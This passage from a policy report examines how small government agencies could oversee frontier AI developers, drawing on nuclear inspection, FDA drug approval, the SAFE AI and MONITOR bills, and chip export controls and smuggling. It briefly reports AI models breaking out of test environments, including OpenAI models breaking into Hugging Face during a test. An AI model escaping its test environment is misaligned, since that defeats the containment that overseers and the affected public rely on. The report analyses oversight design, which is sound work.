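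Most obviously, an official who hopes to work for a company may avoid upsetting it. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. However, the hope of a better job can also make officials stricter. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Banks facing tough regulation want to hire people who understand it, so an official may gain by building a reputation for toughness.

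An AI official assigned to one developer is probably more like the patent examiner. The company can see what the official does for or against it, and it can pay several times a government salary. The developer's rivals would also want to hire the official, who would have learned its technical secrets.

Inspectors can also be captured without hoping for a job at the developer. People who share a building and a professional language tend to start seeing problems the same way. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to examine its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up to their own superiors. AI officials may be especially susceptible, because many would come from the same universities and research groups as the developers' safety staff and may regard those staff as allies.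 They would often be right about that, which would make it harder for them to notice they were losing their independence.

### Rotation, outside review and cooling-off periods

Agencies can move officials to a different firm after a few years. Wills lists rotation at least every five years among the remedies that an AI supervisor could borrow from banking. Some of the best evidence for rotation comes from private inspections of factories that supply international brands. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these inspections and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Familiarity may have made the auditors lenient, but some of the difference could also come from problems that factories fixed after the first visit.

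In September 2025 the NRC raised its limit on how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant from seven years, the limit since 1997, to ten, with exceptions. Its staff argued that longer tours use people more efficiently and that other safeguards would catch an inspector who had lost objectivity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the NRC had issued contradictory rules in 2024, with a strict limit in one document and exceptions in another, and that this could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. It did not find that long tours had made inspectors biased.

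Longer tours appeal to agencies with few staff because inspectors spend a smaller share of their time learning a firm. Suppose a newcomer takes six months to learn a firm, and a team has two members who leave at different times. With three-year tours, someone on the team is still learning for 12 of every 36 months, or a third of the time. With ten-year tours, it is a tenth of the time.

An inspector's technical knowledge of an AI company goes out of date within a year or two, so an agency would lose less by rotating inspectors there than at a reactor that runs for decades. It would mostly lose the inspector's memory of what the company had promised and which employees answered honestly, though good notes can preserve some of this. Developers would probably object to an inspector moving directly to a competitor, so the agency would need strict confidentiality rules.

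Outside review catches different problems. The NRC's inspector general investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed violations found by inspectors, and did not substantiate it. The investigation did find an issue that the plant had never resolved, though it did not raise a safety concern. In another case, the inspector general compared inspection reports from all four regions and found that they gave the public inconsistent detail about what inspectors had examined. The NRC responded with training and plans to clarify its rules, which are modest improvements. At Davis-Besse, the important outside reviews came only after the hole had been found.

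A stronger form of review gives two agencies authority over the same firm. Federal and state examiners take turns at some American banks, and Correia and colleagues could see from the alternating grades that one side was more lenient. An American developer that also sells in Europe already has two potential supervisors, CAISI and the AI Office. If they examined the same model separately, a large difference in their findings would give each a reason to check its own work.

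Cooling-off periods temporarily stop officials from joining firms they supervised. American law has imposed a one-year ban on senior bank examiners since 2005. There is little evidence that such bans change officials' behaviour, and a short one probably does little to reduce the financial incentive to move. If a job at an AI company pays $1 million a year more than a government post and lasts ten years, a one-year ban removes about a tenth of the gain. A three-year ban removes more, but it would also discourage some good candidates from joining the agency.

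### Government evaluators inside AI companies

Three members of Congress, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, have proposed something close to resident inspectors for AI. They published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026. Jacobs complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. A draft of the text followed on 2 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

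The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require people to keep meaningful control over AI research.

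To enforce that last requirement, evaluators would need to know which models work on the company's own research, what those models can do without a person's approval, and how often people overrule them. They could not learn this by testing finished models. In October the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such a rule would give evaluators a written account to compare with what they saw.

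Evaluators would need several other kinds of access. With full test logs, including the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, they could check whether a summary was fair. With a version of the model that has no safeguards, they could test what it would do if somebody removed those safeguards. Alerts from the company's internal monitoring would reveal misbehaviour that never reached a formal report. Evaluators should also be able to talk to safety staff without a manager in the room, since an employee who thinks a test was inadequate may not say so in writing.

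This access creates a security risk, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights is another target for spies. The simplest precaution is for evaluators to do their most sensitive work on the company's premises and machines, and never take away a copy of the weights. This is a better reason for working on site than observing employees.

The workload depends heavily on what counts as a new model. Suppose a test takes four officials two weeks, and each official works 44 weeks a year. Testing ten models a year would take the equivalent of about two full-time officials. But a developer might put an updated version into internal use every week, and testing all of those would take between nine and ten officials. If the law covered only major versions, a company could avoid testing by making large changes in small steps.

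Evaluators would also need agreed ways to judge what they found. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan for federal regulation depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Government staff inside a company would face the same problem. They might see a worrying result and have no standard for deciding whether it is serious enough to object to.

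The draft is not law, and only one Republican has backed it. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so evaluators would probably not start work until the end of 2028 even if Congress passed it in the middle of 2027. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the government would have to decide when to use it without warnings from evaluators inside the developer.

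## Can a rule that nothing is released without approval make up for a small staff?

Congress could forbid developers to release a model until an agency has approved it. This helps a small agency because it leaves most of the work to the developer, which has to run the tests, write them up and answer questions. If something is missing, officials only have to ask for it. An agency that relies on fines has to discover a breach, prove it and defend its case in court, while the developer keeps selling its model.

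Delay also costs the company far more than the agency. On the earlier figures, a month's wait for approval would cost Anthropic about $570 million, nearly three times the expected European fine, and unlike the fine, the loss is certain. An official can impose that delay with a letter asking for one more test, though the company would lose just as much if the test were pointless.

The best-known agency with this kind of rule is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, attributes much of the FDA's strength to its control over which products enter the market.

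### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In August 1960 Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA as one of seven full-time medical reviewers, alongside four part-time ones. A month later the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans had been taking since 1957. Kelsey's supervisors expected an easy first case.

The drug law of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, and the agency could extend that period to at most 180 days. If Kelsey had put the file aside, Merrell could have started selling thalidomide that November.

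Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought that much of the evidence was doctors' testimonials and that the studies of long-term use were inadequate. Just before the 60 days ran out, Kelsey told Merrell that its application was incomplete. The 60 days started again when the company sent more material, and Kelsey used this rule several times.

In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numb and painful hands and feet after months on thalidomide, and she asked Merrell about it. In May she also asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because a drug that damaged adults' nerves might harm a fetus. Merrell had no such evidence. Its staff contacted the FDA about fifty times and complained to Kelsey's superiors.

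That November a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to birth defects, and its German maker withdrew it within days. Merrell gave up its application in March 1962. By most estimates the drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs.

Kelsey could withhold approval of thalidomide without having discovered the birth defects, because she only had to see that Merrell had not shown the drug to be safe. This is encouraging for AI, where officials may suspect that a developer's tests are inadequate long before they can say what would go wrong.

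But an approval rule depends on honest evidence. In 1960 the FDA had approved another Merrell drug, a cholesterol treatment called MER/29, based on animal studies that the company had falsified. Patients developed cataracts. The FDA found the false data only in 1962, when inspectors visited Merrell's laboratory after a tip from a former employee.

The rule also did not cover drugs that companies gave away for research. While Kelsey was asking questions, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The company did not have to tell the FDA about these trials or get the patients' consent. The FDA later counted 17 American children with birth defects linked to thalidomide, including some whose mothers had obtained it abroad.

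Since Congress amended the law in October 1962, companies have had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug and can no longer take the agency's silence as permission. They also have to show that the drug works, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and tell the FDA before testing it on people. The amendments required the FDA to inspect American drug factories at least every two years.

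The requirement that drugs work also applied to those the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938. The agency didn't have enough staff to check them all, so it hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose expert panels reviewed more than 3,000 products. An AI approval law would raise the same problem, since hundreds of millions of people would already be using models that nobody had approved.

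### The queue, the fees and the deadlines

An approval rule makes companies wait for a small agency, and drug companies waited a long time for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for a standard new drug had been about 27 months in 1993. American patients often got new medicines later than Europeans did. During the AIDS epidemic, activists protested outside the FDA's offices.

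In 1992 drug companies accepted a law that charged them fees to speed up reviews. The FDA used the fees to hire about 600 more people and promised to review most standard applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six. By 2001 the median approval time was about 14 months. If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still can't sell the drug, but the agency has to explain why when it negotiates the next five years of fees.

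The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees from companies funded 65 percent of the FDA's work in 2022. The institute worries about how closely the agency has to account to those companies for their money, including whether it met its deadlines. The FDA also meets with industry much more often than with the public.

To receive the fees, the FDA had to keep up its own spending on drug reviews, and GAO found that the agency cut staff in its other work as a result. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

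In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals piled up in the last weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. If 2 percent of the other drugs were withdrawn, that would mean about 10 percent of those approved near the deadline. The drugs approved near the deadline also had 4.4 times the odds of later getting the FDA's most serious warning label.

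These estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn, and the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and disputed the result using the agency's own records. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected the data but stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Haste is probably not the whole explanation, because difficult cases may both take longer to review and lead to more safety problems later.

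The deadlines may have been worth having even if they led to some bad decisions. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to new drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But much of the gain came from having more reviewers, so the study does not show that deadlines would work without more staff.

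### Drug factories abroad

A drug company needs the FDA's approval once for each product, but it then makes that product for decades. A reviewer in Maryland cannot see whether a factory in India is still following the approved process. Only an inspection can show that, and the agency again has too few people for the number of places it must visit.

In 2008 American officials linked contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, to dozens of deaths. The active ingredient came from a plant in Changzhou, China, that the FDA had never inspected because it had confused the plant with another with a similar name.

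GAO, which has reported on foreign inspections for decades, found in 2016 that the FDA might never have inspected about 1,000 of some 3,000 foreign plants making drugs for Americans. That was an improvement on earlier years, but the pandemic then stopped most visits. An Associated Press analysis in September 2024 found that the FDA had not inspected about 2,000 plants, in the United States and abroad, since before the pandemic. These were 42 percent of the registered plants it had inspected before May 2019, and more than 340 were in India and China.

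The FDA had also lost experienced inspectors. GAO reported in November 2024 that the FDA did 36 percent fewer drug inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019. In June 2024, 16 percent of its inspector positions were vacant, up from 9 percent in late 2021. The FDA often gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice of a visit, while it gave most American plants none. In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

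The FDA can make up for some of this at the border. If a plant has failed an inspection or has a history of violations, the agency can put its products on an import alert, which lets officials detain shipments without testing each one. The company then has to show that its drugs are acceptable, much as it did when it first applied to sell them.

But the agency can only use this power freely if patients can do without the drug. In late 2022 inspectors found serious violations, including shredded records, at a factory in India owned by Intas, which supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. Intas stopped production, and hospitals soon ran short. An AI agency would similarly find it much harder to withdraw a faulty model that hospitals and banks already depended on than to keep it off the market in the first place.

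### What happens when an AI agency misses its deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a weaker rule than the FDA's. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it was short of people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

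In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) points out that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a stricter bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. The other proposals fall between these two:

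| Rule | If the agency does nothing | Can the agency stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law of 1938 | The company can sell after 60 days, or up to 180 if the agency extends the period | Yes, if the evidence of safety is inadequate |
| US drug law since 1962 | The drug stays off the market | Yes |
| OpenAI's plan | The developer can release the model after the deadline | No |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | The developer can release the model | Only if a federal court agrees |
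| MONITOR Act | The model stays unreleased | Yes |

Like the 1938 law, OpenAI's plan would treat an agency's silence as permission, but it would give CAISI less power than Kelsey had. She could refuse an application or restart the 60-day period by finding the application incomplete.

Suppose CAISI assigns 20 of its 30 staff to testing, in five teams of four, and each team takes two weeks to test a model. Five developers submit three models each on the same day, and the deadline is 30 days. The teams finish ten models in four weeks. Under OpenAI's rule, the developers can release the other five untested two days later. Under the MONITOR Act, those five would have to wait until the end of the sixth week.

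If delay cost as much as in the Anthropic example, those last 12 days would cost a developer about $230 million, or 15 times CAISI's yearly budget. Developers would then have good reason to want CAISI to hire more testers, as drug companies did in 1992. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer with something to hide would prefer CAISI to stay small, and could improve its chances by submitting when the agency was busy.

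The court stage in Anthropic's draft bill would cause a different problem for a small staff. Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government authority to block or deter dangerous releases. But under the draft, which Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and which leaked in October, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model was dangerous. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would not defer to the department and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer and its users. Officials would have to prove the danger themselves, so they would lose the main advantage that Kelsey had. Anthropic has since said it will revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

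Other plans in Congress have differed just as much. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes a bipartisan House draft from June that relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

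A ban on unapproved releases also needs a serious penalty. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have required developers to submit to Energy Department testing before deployment and fined violators at least $1 million a day. If Anthropic broke that rule, the minimum fine would take less than 1 percent of its revenue.

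### Approval without a law

The United States came close to requiring approval in the summer of 2026 without passing any law. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the testing period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order specified that nothing in the section containing this request authorised a mandatory licence for new models.

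The export controls on Mythos and Fable came ten days later. The government then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". The limited release began on 26 June, and by 8 July the administration had lifted its restrictions. A White House official denied that the administration had approved anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

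The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, because developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. That seems right for the summer of 2026, and it shows that a government can delay a release without a large staff. But the administration has not published the testing framework it finished in August, so nobody outside the government knows what a model has to do to pass. Developers therefore can't prepare the right evidence in advance, and the public can't tell whether officials delayed a model because of its risks or because they disliked the company.

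A published standard would be hard to write because AI has no equivalent of the controlled trial the FDA can ask for, in which one group of patients takes the drug and another does not. An official following Kelsey's approach can tell when evidence is missing, but not when to stop asking for more. Without a standard, a cautious AI agency could refuse nearly everything, and a weak one could approve any system submitted with a long enough report.

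### Internal use, updates and published weights

An approval rule that begins at public release would not have covered the incidents of July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate in September for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI draft would cover internal use, but OpenAI's plan would leave internal use to periodic assessments by outside organisations.

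Congress dealt with a similar gap in 1962 by requiring companies to notify the FDA before they tested drugs on people. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An AI law could similarly require approval for public release, but only a short notice period before a developer gives a new model access to the developer's own systems. If the agency did not object during that period, the developer could proceed. A small agency would then not hold up all research, but it would at least know which models existed.

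Developers also change models after release, for example by retraining them, giving them new tools or removing a restriction. When a company changes how it makes a drug, the FDA's requirements depend on the change's likely effect. The company must get approval before making a major change, notify the agency of a moderate one and report minor ones once a year. OpenAI likewise wants clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation.

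A threshold is harder to write for AI, because a small change to a model can have a large effect. Developers would also contest it in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A judge might therefore decide what counts as a new model unless Congress gives any new AI agency explicit authority to interpret its own statute, as the AI Now Institute advises.

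Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download, copy and alter. An agency cannot recall published weights, so approval before publication would be its only chance to prevent harm. The agency would have to test what the model could do once someone removed its safeguards. That is harder than testing a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still fix a fault or cut off a user.

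An American approval rule also would not stop foreign companies, such as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, from publishing the weights of their advanced models. Border officials cannot intercept a download the way the FDA can detain a shipment of drugs at a port. The government could still forbid American companies to offer an unapproved foreign model as a service, which would limit its ordinary commercial use but would not stop a criminal who already had a copy. The government also has some control over the chips that foreign developers need, because companies must get its permission to export the most advanced ones.

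### Slower products and protected incumbents

Economists have long objected that requiring approval keeps useful products from people who need them. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics answered that the number was already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries, so the law was probably responsible for only part of the decline.

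Officials also have a reason to be too slow. If they approve a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but hardly anyone knows whom a delayed drug would have saved. An AI agency would face the same pressure, and a year's delay would matter more because developers replace their models within months. But drug reviews took years partly because trials in people take years. If an AI test takes two weeks, most of the remaining delay would come from waiting for testers to become available, and more staff could shorten that wait.

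Requiring approval could also protect the leading developers from competitors. Khan compares it to a tollbooth that a new company would reach just as it tried to join them. Suppose the evidence for one model costs $20 million to produce. That is about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue, but a tenth of the funds of a start-up that has raised $200 million. But the start-up would also have to spend heavily on chips and staff to get that far, so the approval might not be what stopped it. A high threshold would spare most small companies, and the government could charge small companies less or pay for their tests.

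The harder objection is that whoever controls approval can use it to reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that a president could hold up one company's model while letting a rival's through. It accepts that the government may need a power to restrict models temporarily, but wants it to disclose each decision and let the courts review it. Court review could catch politically motivated refusals, but it could also tie up a small agency for months whenever it had good reasons to refuse a model. The model would still stay off the market during the appeal if the law barred the developer from releasing it.

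## Can chips and computing power serve as the point of control?

An approval rule binds only the companies a government can reach, and it requires officials to judge each model separately. But every frontier developer needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can supply them, which makes chips a choke point.

### From chip designers to data centres

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. Google and Amazon also design their own. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which buys its most precise machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Firms such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers and sell them to data-centre operators. Many developers do not own the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google.

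Nvidia had shipped about 7 million chips from its two latest generations by October 2025, according to company figures cited by Epoch AI, a research group. No agency could track that many chips one by one, but officials can change where new ones go by dealing with a single company. In August 2022 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's best chips to China by sending the company a letter, weeks before it published a general rule.

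A government can block a company from getting chips, or make suppliers report who holds large amounts of computing power. It can also check how the holders use that power, for example to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Governments have long experience of blocking supply, but little of tracking computing power and almost none of checking how it is used.

### The Bureau of Industry and Security

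The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is part of the Commerce Department like CAISI, controls American exports that have both civilian and military uses. It can also control many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it can regulate what a Taiwanese manufacturer sells to a data centre in Malaysia.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
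| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The totals come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The enforcement figures come from Kessler's (2026) testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget*. Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that officials had more leads than they could handle. Congress has not settled the 2027 budget, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million, most of what the bureau wanted. The year before, BIS asked for $303 million and received $235 million.

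The 299 positions include analysts as well as agents and cover everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. Even if they dealt only with AI chips, there would be one position for every 23,000 chips Nvidia had shipped. The staff abroad has grown quickly, from 12 export control officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

Separate staff decide on export licences. In fiscal year 2023 they handled about 38,000 applications for all kinds of goods, taking an average of 38 days each. The 2027 request includes only 38 more positions for engineers and other experts who assess licences and support investigations. Mondaq's *More guards, no guides* warns that the new money may not speed up licensing, because most of it would go to enforcement. In 2025 GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments that review applications before it changes or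 removes a licence's conditions.

### How exporters do most of the checking

BIS can manage with so few people because sellers have to screen their own customers. Before shipping a controlled chip, a company must find out who is buying it, where it will go and what the buyer will use it for. If the destination, buyer or use is restricted, the seller needs a licence. A seller that ignores obvious warning signs is as liable as one that knew the truth.

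BIS also publishes lists of buyers. Sellers need a licence to supply an organisation on the Entity List, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. The Unverified List names companies whose honesty BIS could not confirm. A few officials can add a name to either list, and exporters everywhere must then check for it.

Officials can also visit a buyer, before or after a shipment, to see whether the goods are where they should be. If each of the 25 officials abroad made two of these end-use checks a week for 44 weeks, they could make 2,200 a year. The checks require the host government's cooperation, which China has often delayed. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to move a company to the Unverified List if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after another 60. This gives a company that wants American goods a reason to press its government to let the inspectors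 in.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, used several of these methods. Commerce opened it in 2024 over suspicions that chips were reaching China. According to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents visited it with Singaporean officers.

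Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nuclear inspectors make a similar comparison between a plant's records and its stock. In this case, however, the count was done by Nvidia, which had earned billions of dollars from Megaspeed.

That dependence became awkward in August 2025, when Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents and said that Kessler had given permission to contact them, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case by the book, according to a Commerce official. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. This does not prove that the email caused the pause, and the joint statement describes the transfer as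 the start of a criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) recorded no public charges by 1 December.

CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reports that members of Congress and state officials are asking whether Nvidia itself evaded the rules. Whatever they find, an agency that gets most of its information from one supplier will struggle to investigate that supplier.

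### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The total would be about a third of China's computing power, and roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

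Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts from court documents and news reports, which together allege the diversion of chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had discovered:

total smuggled = smuggling in known cases / share of smuggling that comes to light

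The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on what share of it is detected. If the known cases involved 200,000 H100s, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, but 2 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considered that whole range and took 25 percent as its central value, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud have found similar rates.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by how many chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, though some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

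| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, produced the earliest of these figures (CNAS, 2025). The newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI used part of the same method, so the three figures are not independent.

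In Epoch AI's model, smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, because smugglers had switched to more powerful chips. At the prices in the largest criminal case, all 660,000 would have cost about $12 billion, nearly a hundred times what BIS is spending on enforcement this year.

### Prosecutions and settlements

Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the joint statement. In the largest case, they accused three people linked to Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company over another $300 million worth, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Courts have not yet ruled on most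 of these accusations.

BIS's total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-making machines, agreed to pay $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, but only about three days of the company's revenue. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, paid BIS $95 million, and a case against Bosch ended in penalties of $36 million.

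None of these three settlements was about AI chips. The companies were large, well known and able to pay a fine, whereas a smuggler may have few assets and live abroad. Epoch AI puts the resale price of smuggled chips at 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so a smuggler who buys $1 million of servers could gain $500,000 to $1 million. If the maximum fine is $2 million, the smuggler would have to expect a 25 to 50 percent chance of paying it for the fine alone to make the trade unprofitable. Prison is probably a stronger deterrent for people American police can arrest.

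Peters (2026), the bureau's enforcement chief, wants higher fines and testified in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that violators exploit the agency's "limited numbers". Peters also said that enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. A few large cases can account for most of a year's total, so these figures don't show that each new agent would bring in more than they cost.

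### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

China has the second-largest AI industry, but Epoch AI's figures imply that it had only about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even including smuggled chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) credits export controls with hampering China's access to chips and urges Congress to fund more enforcement.

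Others emphasise how many chips still get through. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that China kept adapting to the controls by exploiting gaps in enforcement and international cooperation. Fortune (2026) also concluded that the penalties had not stopped the flow of chips. A CBS News investigation, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found advanced chips at Chinese-owned companies based in the United States.

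Chinese developers have also had legal ways round the shortage. Huawei makes AI chips in China, though they are less capable than Nvidia's best. Chinese companies could rent computing power in other countries, which Epoch AI's estimate leaves out. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a developer could come close to the leading American models with fewer chips by using them more efficiently.

The American government has also changed its policy. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* describes how President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips, in December 2025 in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that Nvidia had sold none there by late April 2026.

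The controls have almost certainly made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. It is far less clear whether they have delayed Chinese models by much, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought or what they would have done with them.

The harm from having so few inspectors is just as hard to measure. Smuggling grew in 2025 partly because the rules became stricter and banned chips became more valuable, so more agents might only have slowed its growth. Most of the harm probably comes from delay. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't visit it until June 2025, and a developer can train several models in that time.

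### Location checks on exported chips

If chips transmitted their location, officials would know which buyers to visit first. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Secretary to mandate, within a year of its passage, some way of verifying the location of exported AI chips. A House committee approved a version in March 2026.

One method is for a chip to answer a signal from a server in a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time it takes to get an answer limits how far away the chip can be:

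greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow response proves little, because a poor connection could cause it. If foreign data centres held a million of these chips and 1 percent failed to respond in a given month, BIS would have 10,000 chips to ask about. It would therefore need the operators to explain most of the failures before it sent anyone to inspect.

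The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately agreed that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

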